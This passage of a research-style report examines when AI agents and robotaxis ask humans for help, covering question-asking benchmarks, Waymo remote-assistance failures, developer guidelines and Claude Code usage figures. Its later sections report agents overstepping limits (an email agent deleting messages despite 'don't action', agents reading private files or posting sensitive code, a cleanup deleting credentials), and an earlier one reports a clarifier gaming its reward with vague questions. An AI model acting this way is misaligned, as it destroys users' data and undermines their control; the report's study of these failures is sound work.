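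Kiyani and colleagues tested this on medical diagnosis, questions about tables, household planning and mathematics, with three models. For each of the 12 combinations of task and model, they first let the model decide when to seek support and recorded its missed rate. They then set their program to the same rate and compared the number of requests. When the program learned from the text of each task, it needed fewer requests than the model in all 12 combinations. When it used only the model's own confidence, its results were erratic, and it sometimes made far more requests than the model had. This is further evidence against using a model's stated confidence to decide when to ask.

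The comparison is fair in that it holds the error rate constant, but it favours the program somewhat by using the best of several versions for each combination. The mathematical guarantee is much weaker than the experimental results. With random checks on 5% of low-scoring cases, the formula still guarantees nothing after 1,000 cases where support would have helped. After 100,000 such cases, it guarantees with 95% confidence that the missed rate is within about 9 percentage points of the limit.

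The method suits tools better than people. Its random checks deliberately ask for help that probably isn't needed, which matters little when the agent queries a database but would annoy a manager. Kiyani and colleagues also treat every request as equally burdensome, and in most of their tests the program needed the correct answer to judge whether support had helped. Without an answer key, they suggest checking whether support changed the agent's output. This would work only if the support is reliable, since a guest's wrong answer can change the output too.

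### Setting the price of a question

The HiL-Bench training penalizes useless questions only lightly. A question that finds a gap earns a reward of 0.3 immediately and, in a task with four gaps, another 0.25 at the end, while one that finds none loses 0.1. The model therefore gains, on average, from any question with more than about a 15% chance of finding a gap. It could ask five useless questions for each useful one and still gain reward overall, although few colleagues would tolerate that many useless questions.

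A larger penalty can produce the opposite problem, in which the model stops asking before it has learned to ask well. Suppose one in five of an untrained model's questions finds a gap. With a penalty of 0.1, each question gains 0.03 on average, so training encourages the model to keep asking, which gives it practice. With a penalty of 0.3, each question loses 0.13 on average, so training discourages asking. A designer could avoid this by starting with a small penalty and raising it as the questions improve.

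The right penalty for asking a question also varies between users. *Ask or Answer* describes a system that corrects health misinformation and learns when a question is worth asking, taking into account how much users know about health and how committed they are to a false belief. It used about 30% fewer turns than always asking, though always asking is an easy standard to beat. Li, Wu and Meng compare CIGAsk with a model by Berant and colleagues (2025) that takes the penalty for a question as an input. A designer could give such a model a higher penalty when the person is in a meeting, instead of fixing one penalty during training.

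### Habits learned from simulated users

Deng and colleagues found that their clarifier learned to ask vague questions when trained with a helpful simulated user. It would ask, for example, "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?", and the simulated user would reveal the next part of its hidden instructions. The clarifier thus earned a high reward without identifying anything that was missing. The researchers then trained it with a stricter simulated user that replied "No, that's all" to vague questions, and tested it with the original one.

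None of the six experiments described in detail here used a real person to answer the agent:

| Experiment | What supplied the answers | How it treated a vague question |
|---|---|---|
| AskBench | A language model with the checklist | Revealed only what the question asked for |
| HiL-Bench training | A language model with a list of gaps | Replied "irrelevant question" |
| CIGAsk | GPT-4o, which knew the intended meaning | Repeated the request, in the published example |
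| Matsnev | The test program | Revealed the full request whenever the agent chose to ask, so wording didn't matter |
| Deng and colleagues | A language model with the customer's goal | Refused to elaborate in training, but was more obliging in tests |
| Kiyani and colleagues | Stored data, a database or a stronger model | Didn't arise in most tasks, because a request released stored information |

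Training with a strict simulated user prevents one bad habit but can create others. HiL-Bench's answering program resolves at most one gap per question, so a model does best by sending a separate message for each gap. AskBench gives its highest reward for asking to a message that covers the whole checklist, which can have six items, so a model can do well by sending a questionnaire. These habits suit the answering programs, but a busy manager would probably prefer one message to four, and two questions to six if two would settle the matter. An agent can learn those preferences only from people or from a simulation that reproduces them.

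## Deployment records: robotaxis and their remote assistants

Robotaxis carry passengers without a human driver, and when their software is unsure, it can ask staff who may be thousands of miles away. The most complete records are about Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, because two of its failures led to official inquiries.

### How a Waymo car asks

In a letter to Senator Edward Markey (2026), Waymo's head of operations, Ryan McNamara, described how the company's cars ask people for help. When a car meets an ambiguous situation, its software sends a request to a remote assistant, sometimes even when it could confidently continue alone. The request goes to an available assistant certified for that kind of question. Some requests are simple, such as checking whether the cabin is clean, while others involve suggesting a path around an obstacle. Many requests are multiple-choice, according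 to a Waymo statement quoted in The Autopian's *A lot of the reactions to Waymo AVs using human intervention*.

Replies take seconds on average. The car keeps working on the problem while it waits, and McNamara says it resolves the "vast majority" of requests before anyone answers. These requests are much like the withdrawn questions in the earlier queuing model. The car can also reject the answer. In one example, a car delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter that path.

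Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time in February 2026 for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. These figures are already old, since Waymo served six US cities then, and The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) says it served 15 by August.

The staffing figures are not enough to work out how often the cars request help. The fleet drove about four million miles a week, or 340 miles for each hour that an assistant was on duty. If each answer took 30 seconds, assistants who were never idle could answer one question per 2.8 miles driven. If they were idle 90% of the time, they would answer one per 28 miles.

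*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, says that all seven companies his staff asked refused to disclose how often their cars request remote help. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and said that the raw number of requests matters little because so many resolve themselves. That doesn't justify withholding the figure, since Waymo could also publish the number of requests that were answered. Motional, another of the seven, disclosed that unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%. Without the totals, these percentages don't show how much less often its cars ask for help.

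### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights that day. The cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it's safe to cross. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution when it first deployed its cars, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world*.

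The arrangement worked for several hours. Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that at about 5 p.m. confirmation requests began to far exceed their usual number, and replies slowed. Some cars stayed at dark intersections while they waited for an answer, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

Waymo reported in its filing that 829 of its vehicles drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The city's transportation authority, the SFCTA, says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it seems to have counted stops as cars. Some of the stops were in ordinary traffic jams, so unanswered questions didn't cause them all. After more than 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. The remainder fits the SFCTA's figure of at least 63 cases in which someone had to retrieve a car by hand.

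A few cars caused the worst effects. According to the SFCTA, at least three got in the way of emergency crews. An ambulance lost 40 minutes, and fire crews found their way blocked at two fires, including the one at the substation.

Asking for confirmation is sensible when a remote assistant is available, because it takes a few seconds and may prevent a dangerous mistake. An assistant usually is available, since cars in different places need help at different times. But during the blackout, hundreds of cars needed help with the same problem on the same evening, so availability could no longer be assumed.

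Suppose the assistants can answer ten of these questions a minute. If eight arrive each minute, most cars wait only seconds. If sixteen arrive, the queue grows by six a minute, so after 20 minutes 120 cars are waiting and the next one to ask will wait 12 minutes, long enough to block a street. A car programmed to weigh only its own delay will still ask, because it ignores the delay it causes to every car behind it.

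The order in which remote assistants answer requests also matters. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free one car before another could move. That is difficult if the system treats each car separately. Smith also suspected that the industry is poor at sorting and assigning requests when there are more than its staff can handle. This was speculation, but Waymo's later account of a backlog is consistent with it. Smith also suggested that the cars might have rejected everything the assistants proposed, but there is no similar support for this.

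Waymo has since added a way to mark a whole region as blacked out. This is probably the most useful change, because every car can look up the outage instead of the fleet sending hundreds of separate questions. The company also added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dead traffic lights, and told the city that it had created a system for deciding which problems to handle first.

The first two changes are specific to blackouts, and a flood or an earthquake could produce a rush of different questions. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, described a more general safeguard in its own letter to Markey. The company monitors how busy its assistants are and, if necessary, brings in more of them, transfers requests to another centre or reduces the number of robotaxis available.

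A car also needs something safe to do if nobody answers. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, says that an Aurora driverless truck should remain safe without a reply, for example by pulling off the freeway. Waymo's cars can look for a place to pull over if they lose their connection. In the blackout, however, the cars were still connected but the remote assistants were too busy to reply, so the cars waited. A time limit on each question would let a car treat a very late answer like a lost connection.

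How a robotaxi waits for a remote assistant affects how autonomous it is. Engineers call a vehicle "level 4" if it can reach a safe state without human help, and "level 3" if a person must be ready to take over. Smith says a car arguably belongs in level 3 if it waits by pausing in a live traffic lane in a way a human driver wouldn't.

### The school bus in Austin

The blackout was a failure to get answers in time. In Austin, Texas, a car got an answer promptly, but it was wrong.

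Just before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. Texas law requires traffic to stop for such a bus. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It asked a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four before the Waymo and one after it, but there was no crash.

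The car's decision to stop suggests that it had some evidence of active signals. Suppose it gave this a probability of 0.9, and that assistants answer such questions correctly 95% of the time. After hearing "No", the probability should be

(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 0.32

There would still be almost a one-in-three chance that children were boarding. If wrongly passing the bus is 100 times as bad as waiting needlessly, the car should go only when that chance is below about 1%. With the same starting belief, a "No" from an assistant who is right 99% of the time leaves the chance at 8%. The assistant would have to be right about 99.9% of the time for one "No" to be enough.

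These numbers are invented, and nobody outside Waymo knows how the car combined the answer with its own evidence. But they illustrate why a car that has stopped for a good reason shouldn't drive on after just one contrary reply when a mistake could kill a child. It could ask a second assistant, or it could wait, because a school bus soon pulls in its stop arms and drives away, and the car can detect that without help.

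Markey's office argues that the incident casts doubt on the companies' assurances that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. The doubt seems justified for questions like this one. A car can check a suggested path against what its sensors detect, as it did with the cyclist, but it has a harder time checking an answer about something it was already unsure of. Its collision avoidance would presumably still make it brake for a child it could see, but if the lane were empty, it would have no evidence that "No" was wrong.

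The office also asks whether a slow connection or an assistant without a US driving licence was to blame. A slow connection seems unlikely, because Waymo's median one-way delay for its US centres is about 150 milliseconds and the stop arms were still out when the car moved off. The lack of a US licence is also a less likely cause, because the assistant was in Michigan and the assistants with foreign licences work in the Philippines.

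The question's wording may have contributed. It combines two questions, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are on, so a "No" doesn't show which one the assistant was answering. Separate options for flashing lights, an extended stop arm and "can't tell" would give the car more information to compare with what its sensors detect.

Waymo's cars had already been passing school buses because of their own mistaken inferences. The company described the problem in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a recall notice filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. Some cars stopped for a bus, wrongly concluded that they were in its way, and drove on to clear the road. Waymo finished updating all 3,067 affected vehicles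 on 17 November and issued the recall in December.

That update couldn't prevent an assistant from giving a wrong answer in January. Waymo had already blamed an assistant's incorrect prompt when one of its cars ran a red light in 2024, according to The Verge.

The regulator isn't satisfied that the update worked, and in November 2026 it opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall fixed the problem, covering 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the regulator had identified came after the update. This doesn't prove that the update failed, because the faulty software was in wide use for only about two months, while the period after the update was much longer and included the January incident. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA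 Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

The NTSB has published the sequence of events but hasn't determined the probable cause. It isn't yet clear whether the main fault was the picture the assistant saw, the question, the assistant's judgement or the weight the car gave to the answer.

The Austin school district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when children were usually being picked up or dropped off, as an email from the regulator shows (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). This would have inconvenienced passengers, but it would not have depended on the software or a remote assistant recognising a stopped bus.

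### Remote staff and people at the scene

Remote assistants can answer one car's request and move on to the next within seconds, but an assistant in Michigan can't push a stalled car out of the road, so Waymo also depends on people who happen to be nearby.

Police officers can be very effective at helping robotaxis. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes an officer who had to move a Waymo car at the scene of a shooting in Austin. The officer got into the front seat after about 30 seconds, took nearly a minute to switch off the automated driving while talking to the company, and drove the car into a garage. Waymo says this took less than three minutes in total. Officers, unlike bystanders, also have the authority to direct traffic.

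But those three minutes would otherwise have gone to an emergency. A remote assistant loses little by answering a car, since that is the job, while an officer or firefighter may be leaving someone who needs help more urgently. During the blackout, emergency workers moved at least two Waymo cars themselves. At a hearing in March 2026, San Francisco officials and Waymo agreed that the company relied too much on emergency workers. Smith describes such help as a public subsidy for the development and operation of these vehicles.

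It also doesn't reliably relieve the remote staff, because emergency workers who need to move a car may have to call the company first. In the blackout, the rush of requests delayed answers on their hotline too. City officials said one response took almost an hour.

Passengers are the nearest people to ask, but they can't always answer. Waymo's support staff contact riders when the software detects that a trip has been interrupted, but a sleeping rider may not respond. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes a rider in Los Angeles who woke to find firefighters opening the door and asking if he was OK. Passengers can report how they feel or what they can see, but they shouldn't have to decide whether the car may cross an intersection, because they hired it to avoid driving.

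Companies can reduce their dependence on emergency workers by sending their own staff, as Motional says it may do when remote help isn't enough. They can also let remote staff move the car. Tesla allows this as a last resort, at no more than 10 miles an hour, partly to avoid waiting for a first responder. Waymo has a tool that can prompt a stopped car to leave a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but by February 2026 it had used the tool only in training. Connection delays are more dangerous when a person is driving remotely, so remote driving suits a short move out of a traffic lane better than a journey.

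A sensible order is therefore to ask remote staff first, send the company's own crew if the car needs physical help, and call emergency workers only when the car is in their way or someone is in danger. In a citywide emergency, this works only if the company has enough crews nearby. At the March hearing, Waymo declined to say when it would increase its capacity to respond.

### Why incident records give no error rate

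Incident records can show that a particular kind of failure happens, and sometimes exactly how. The Austin report gives the car's question, the assistant's answer and the order in which vehicles passed the bus. Much of this came from cameras on the bus, so it doesn't depend on Waymo's account. A benchmark with a simulated user could not have shown that a trained employee would answer "No" to that question on a real street.

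The public can't calculate how often remote assistants are wrong, because it knows neither how many wrong answers they have given nor how many answers they have given in total. The two known wrong answers might be almost all of them, or just the few that led a car to break a traffic law on camera. Regulators would probably never hear about a wrong answer that only sent a car on a longer route.

The school-bus incidents are hard to count. The Austin district documented 19 violations, Waymo's recall notice linked 12 citations to the software fault, and the regulator's latest summary lists eight citations from the district. These figures may be consistent, because a violation doesn't always lead to a citation and the notice covers only one cause. Bot Mutiny points out that the regulator's total is confidential. When NHTSA began investigating in October 2025, it had to infer from the fleet's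 two million miles a week that earlier incidents were likely.

Needless questions are even harder to find. California counts a stop of two minutes or more as a "stoppage event" if the car can't proceed without outside help. Waymo objects that unless an expert reviews each stop, people can't always be certain the help was necessary. The objection is fair, because if an assistant confirms that a car may cross and it crosses, the record doesn't show whether it would have crossed safely without the confirmation.

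A car leaves even less evidence when it fails to ask a question it should have asked. If it wrongly infers that it should pass a bus, it may never send a request, so investigators can't find the mistake in a log of requests. They need footage from the bus's cameras or the car's own sensor data.

According to McNamara's letter, Waymo's cars had 90% fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone over their first 127 million driverless miles than human drivers did in the same areas. That is strong evidence that the service as a whole is safer than human drivers, but it covers the cars and their remote assistants together, so it can't show whether the assistants prevented crashes, caused a few or made no difference.

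Waymo could answer much of this from its own data. It logs every interaction between assistants and cars, and it judges assistants on accuracy and speed. For each kind of question, it could publish how many requests its cars send, how many the cars resolve themselves, how long the rest take to get an answer, and how many answers a later review finds wrong. To learn which questions are unnecessary, it could replay a sample in simulation without the assistant's answer, as Jiang and colleagues did with their exploring robot.

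Such figures would need careful reading, because a company whose cars ask more often may simply be more cautious. Companies also have little reason to publish them if their competitors don't. A legal requirement would remove that obstacle, and Senator Edward J. Markey's office has announced a bill that would include reporting rules, as well as standards for remote assistants' locations, qualifications and connection delays.

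## Deployment records: software agents, their users and developers' rules

Companies that build software agents publish more about asking people than robotaxi companies do. They have released the rules they want their models to follow and some figures on how often agents stop to ask a person.

### What developers tell their models

Anthropic uses its constitution in training and treats it as the final authority on how Claude should behave. In it, Anthropic warns that stopping to wait for a person can waste a lot of time on long tasks that Claude does alone. It wants Claude to look for ways to avoid this, such as sending a question and continuing with other work, or making choices that are clear and easy to reverse. It also wants Claude to take special care before a destructive action, when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay.

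The *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, gives an example of a misunderstanding in which a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. To avoid this, OpenAI wants the model to work out which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". It also wants agents to keep to a scope agreed with the user, which covers acceptable side effects and when to pause for approval. But OpenAI expects an agent to fill in many missing details itself, as long as it controls its real-world effects.

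*On OpenAI’s Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier edition, lists stating assumptions and asking clarifying questions as a guideline. Developers and users can override guidelines, so a company building a product on the model can tell it to ask less. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. Under the new version, instructions are ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value, and the model uses its judgement where instructions don't cover the situation.

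Both companies' rules would have the agent check before emptying the desktop. They differ when a mistake is easy to undo but wastes a lot of work. If someone asks for a booking system without saying whether customers will use it on a website or in a phone app, Anthropic's advice leans towards picking one, flagging the choice and carrying on, because the user can discard the result. OpenAI's leans towards asking, because three hours of work depend on the assumption. Neither rule is strict enough to decide the case, and a sensible agent following either would send the question and start on the parts that both versions need.

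Neither company says how likely a misunderstanding has to be before the agent should ask, or how many minutes of wasted work are worth one interruption. Fixed numbers would probably do harm, since the right cut-off depends on the stakes and on how busy the person is. But leaving it to judgement means nobody can tell from the rules how often an agent will ask. Anthropic also warns that training may not produce the behaviour its rules describe. The program around the model also affects how often it asks, as Trinh and colleagues found with coding tools whose instructions discouraged questions.

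### When Claude Code stops to ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the best public figures on how often an agent asks questions. It covers about 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, from late 2025 and early 2026. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. It also asked more often than users interrupted it. The software company Cosmic reports that on the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked a question in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted it in 7.1%. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent.

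The researchers had Claude sort the reasons for stopping. The last column here matches them to the kinds of missing thing described at the start:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | A preference |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | A fact, or someone to run the test |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | What the user meant |
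| To request credentials or access | 12% | Permission, in practice |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | Permission |

About half of the stops concerned what the user wanted, and about a quarter concerned permission. Needless questions are most likely among the 21% of stops for test results, because an agent with the right access could run many tests itself. The figures don't show how often agents had that access.

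Asking more on harder tasks is only weak evidence that an agent asks at the right times. Anthropic points out that Claude may still stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions, and that features such as Plan Mode, where the agent proposes a plan before starting, may affect the numbers. An agent that asked at random points would also ask more during longer tasks, which could skew counts by whole task. Counting by turn reduces that problem.

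The interruptions give some indication of how often the agent should have asked a question but didn't. In 32% of them, the user was supplying missing technical context or correcting something. If that share also holds for the most complex tasks, users stepped in for this reason in about 2% of turns, while the agent asked questions in 16%. The 2% may overcount missed questions, because some corrections were for plain errors that no question would have prevented. It may also undercount them, because users can only correct what they notice.

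Among Anthropic employees, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The tasks were presumably different in the two months, and the employees were also learning, so the model can't account for all of the improvement.

### Agents that wait most of the day

Other figures give the impression that agents ask far too much. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) concluded that human attention now limits what the company's agents can produce. By August 2026, the agents that employees directed were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person's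 input.

The 80% idle figure means that people take much longer to come back to an agent than the agent takes to work. An agent that works for two minutes and then waits eight is idle 80% of the time, whether it stopped to ask a question or had finished. The figure presumably includes both kinds of waiting, so it isn't evidence that agents ask too many questions.

An idle agent isn't necessarily a problem, either. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026), a software engineer's commentary on the study, notes that the study never discusses whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business. Someone with ten sessions open, each idle 80% of the time, still has two agents working on average. Responding twice as fast would halve the wait and finish each piece of work 40% sooner, but the person would be interrupted more. As the theory of shared attention showed, this is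 worthwhile for an urgent task but not for most others.

How employees spend their time is stronger evidence of a burden. The share of their Claude sessions spent managing agents, for instance by building tools to monitor them, rose from 10% to 22%. Hochstein reports that engineers and researchers would need 424 hours to read everything their agents write in a week, more than the 168 hours a week contains. People can't supervise agents by reading everything, so they depend on the agents to point out what needs their attention.

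The agents don't show well how urgent their requests are. One engineer compared them to children, where one who announces that "it's an emergency that my juice box is opened" sounds as alarmed as another who is bleeding. Some employees have built an agent that sorts the other agents' requests. That may help, but it can only use the information in those requests. A person or a program could rank the requests if each one stated what is blocked and what the agent will do if nobody replies.

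Waiting also causes problems for people who do want to answer promptly. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) reports that 12 people who used agents every day felt they were wasting time if they stayed to watch, but lost the context they needed if they switched to something else. The office workers Iqbal and Horvitz studied had similar trouble getting back to a task after an email. With agents, the question may arrive after the person has forgotten what the agent was doing.

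Anthropic's employees build Claude and use it more heavily than almost anyone, and one described constant pressure to "use Claude for everything", so their experience is better evidence of what heavy use leads to than of what most offices are like now.

### Vague requests and wrong guesses

*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 249,834 Claude.ai conversations from April and May 2026, excluding Claude Code and Anthropic's other agents. Most users gave vague, high-level goals and asked for everything at once.

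The Stanford researchers found friction, meaning anything that slowed the user's progress towards a goal, in 49.7% of conversations. In 42.0% of those, or about 21% of all conversations, the friction came from a vague request combined with a wrong interpretation by the model. In another 18.8% of the conversations with friction, it came from a vague request alone.

Vague requests were the norm, so Claude must often have guessed well enough to cause no trouble, and asking about every vague request would have interrupted those conversations too. Friction, as defined, also includes clarification loops, so a model that asked more would reduce one kind of friction and add another. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that Claude should have asked a question in one conversation out of five.

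A wrong guess in a chat is also often easy to fix, because the user can read the answer and type a correction. For example, asking for a new recipe because the first one contains meat takes hardly more effort than answering a question about meat beforehand. Users tried to repair the misunderstanding directly in about half of the conversations with friction, and 62% of those conversations had productive outcomes. Merely rewording the request worked less well.

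That argument weakens as the stakes rise. Of the conversations the researchers could rate, 56% involved work with consequences for other people or work that would be hard to undo, such as drafting contracts. Conversations about high-stakes work averaged 12.4 turns, compared with 6.5 for trivial tasks, and the requests were somewhat more precise. But a user who doesn't know that a contract clause depends on local law can't correct a wrong guess about where they live, so the model should ask.

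A language model assigned the labels behind all these numbers. To protect privacy, the researchers saw only groups of conversations with summaries. They had tested each type of label on ten conversations from another dataset. The model at first agreed with people 56% of the time, and the researchers rewrote its instructions until it agreed on all ten. Agreement on the examples used for tuning is weak evidence of accuracy on new ones, so "about one in five" is a rough estimate.

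### The agent that already had its answer

An agent can have all the information it needs and still lack permission to act, so permission needs separate treatment. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes the best-known recent case. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, used the open-source agent OpenClaw on a real email account. Yue told it to suggest messages to archive or delete, and added, "don't action until I tell you to".

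The same arrangement had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. The real inbox was much bigger, and the instruction apparently dropped out when the agent condensed the contents to fit the model's working memory. The agent started deleting emails. Yue used a phone to tell it to stop, but it didn't, and Yue had to run to the computer that hosted it. When asked afterwards whether it remembered the instruction, the agent replied, "Yes, I remember, and I violated it".

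That reply is poor evidence of what went wrong, because a language model can produce a plausible confession after rereading the conversation, regardless of what was in its context when it acted. If the instruction did drop out of the context, the agent was acting without the rule rather than choosing to disobey it.

A model better at spotting vague requests wouldn't have helped either, because Yue had settled the matter in advance. A check outside the model would have helped. The program that runs the agent could have blocked all deletions until it had recorded Yue's approval, and condensing would not have removed that check. It could also have given Yue a stop button that worked from a phone.

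### Exceeding authority in one run out of five

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, tested how often agents exceed their authority. The researchers, mostly at Northeastern and Carnegie Mellon universities, built 286 tasks from 44 real cases in which an agent went beyond its instructions. Each task specifies what the principal asked for, what counts as finishing, and which actions would exceed the agent's authority. In one, the principal asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent finds the fix, but it also uses the principal's account to post a reply containing sensitive code.

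Zhang and colleagues ran four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three agent programs, for 6,864 runs in total. The agents could finish every task without exceeding their authority, but nothing blocked them from exceeding it, and they did so in 19.2% of runs. The lowest rate was 10.5%, for a combination that used GPT-5.6 Sol, and the highest was 26.6%, for one that used GLM 5.3.

Overall, agents overstepped about as often at high reasoning effort (19.1%) as at low effort (19.3%). In matched pairs of tasks, they overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5% of runs) than when the task contained a malicious instruction (17.6%). Developers have worked hard on malicious instructions, which may be why agents now handle them better than ordinary pressure to do a bit extra.

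An agent that looks things up instead of asking can exceed its authority. When a user asked for a quarterly target that should have been in the agent's workspace, Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the home directory outside the workspace and read a private finance file. Most of the earlier advice to search first assumes that the agent is allowed to read anything it can access.

Agents could also ask the principal, played by a language model. It replied whenever an agent contacted it and refused anything out of bounds. Agents asked before finishing in 31.8% of runs, ranging from 8.3% for Gemini to 45.6% for Claude Sonnet 5. They overstepped in 14.0% of the runs in which they asked, compared with 21.6% of the others. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, agent program, effort and type of task.

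This is only an association, since runs in which an agent asks may differ in other ways. Even if asking explained the whole gap, having every agent consult its principal would have lowered the overall rate only from 19.2% to 14.0%, leaving almost three-quarters of the overstepping. The simulated principal never approved a forbidden action, so agents that consulted it and still overstepped must have asked about something else or ignored the reply. Telling agents to ask more isn't enough if they ask which file to open and then post to the forum without asking.

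The 19.2% figure doesn't measure how often agents exceed their authorisation in ordinary use. Zhang and colleagues built the tasks from known failures and added pressures that tempt agents to overstep, while most everyday requests contain no such temptation. Their claim that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep on one of them is therefore too strong. The test could also undercount, because it looks only for forbidden actions listed in advance. The figure is still useful for comparing agents and for showing that the problem isn't confined to one product.

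### Too many questions and too few

Complaints that agents ask too many questions and complaints that they ask too few can both be valid, because they tend to be about different questions.

The complaint about too many questions applies best to routine approvals. By default, Claude Code needs the user's approval for each action, in addition to any questions the model decides to ask. Newer users turn on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, so they seem to have moved from approving every step to watching for problems. Anthropic attributes the change mostly to growing trust, though tedium probably plays a part too.

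The complaint that agents ask too few questions applies to actions that are hard to undo or that use someone's name or private data, and to vague requests where the user won't be able to spot a wrong guess.

Someone who has approved a hundred harmless edits may switch the prompts off, and then nothing outside the model can stop the agent from making a harmful deletion. SmarterArticles describes a test by Yubin Qu and colleagues in which Claude Code, asked to do a cleanup, deleted every file it found, including the only copy of a set of production credentials. A user who had turned on automatic approval would have had no chance to object.

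So it makes sense to ask for approval much less often, and to make the remaining requests impossible to skip. In Anthropic's study of nearly a million actions by agents that outside companies had built on its models, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If agents asked only before irreversible actions, one that took 250 actions in an afternoon would need approval for about two, and a person is much more likely to read two requests properly than 250.

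Claude estimated the 0.8% from single actions, without seeing the rest of the session. Half of the actions came from software engineering, where things are unusually easy to undo, so an agent that manages an inbox or a bank account would have to ask more often. Requiring approval only for irreversible actions would also miss some that the user hasn't authorised. Archiving someone's emails is easy to undo, but Yue hadn't authorised that either. A better rule would require approval for anything irreversible and anything the instruction rules out, and let the agent do the rest without asking.

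Questions about preferences are harder to judge, because a count of stops doesn't show how much work a wrong guess would have wasted. Choices between approaches made up 35% of Claude Code's stops. Programmers can usually undo a change to their code, so in many of those cases Claude Code might have done better to pick an approach and flag the assumption. But if the wrong approach would have meant redoing a day's work, the question was worth asking.

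### Questions that never reached the log

As with Waymo's cars, a log of questions can't show which ones an agent should have asked but didn't. A wrong guess may appear in the records as an interruption or a correction if the user notices it, but one that nobody notices looks the same as a right guess.

Agents must make a great many guesses. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people typically make most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude makes most of those about how to do it. Claude could have asked the user about each of its decisions, and in nearly every case it was right not to. Researchers can't identify the few exceptions from a log of finished work without knowing what the user would have said.

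Users who give up are also hard to detect. Shao and colleagues could count people who started again in the same chat but not those who started again in a new window, so they think their figure for restarts may be too low. In 7% of interruptions of Claude Code, users stopped it because they had enough help to continue alone. Some of them may have been satisfied, and others just tired of explaining.

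Listing an agent's assumptions while it works can reveal the questions it didn't ask. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* describes Sidecar, an assistant that reads another agent's work in progress and shows the user the decisions that agent made without asking. In a test with 16 people, Sidecar helped them notice what they had left out of their requests. It relies on a language model to recognise assumptions, so it will miss some, but users can object to the ones it shows them.

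A developer could use the same idea to measure missed questions. It could take a random sample of finished sessions from users who agree to take part, have a second model list the main assumptions the agent made, and ask each user which were wrong and which the agent should have asked about. The sample has to be small, because the survey also interrupts users. Users should say what the agent should have asked before they learn how the work turned out. Otherwise they will tend to name whatever went wrong, including things nobody could reasonably have thought to ask about.
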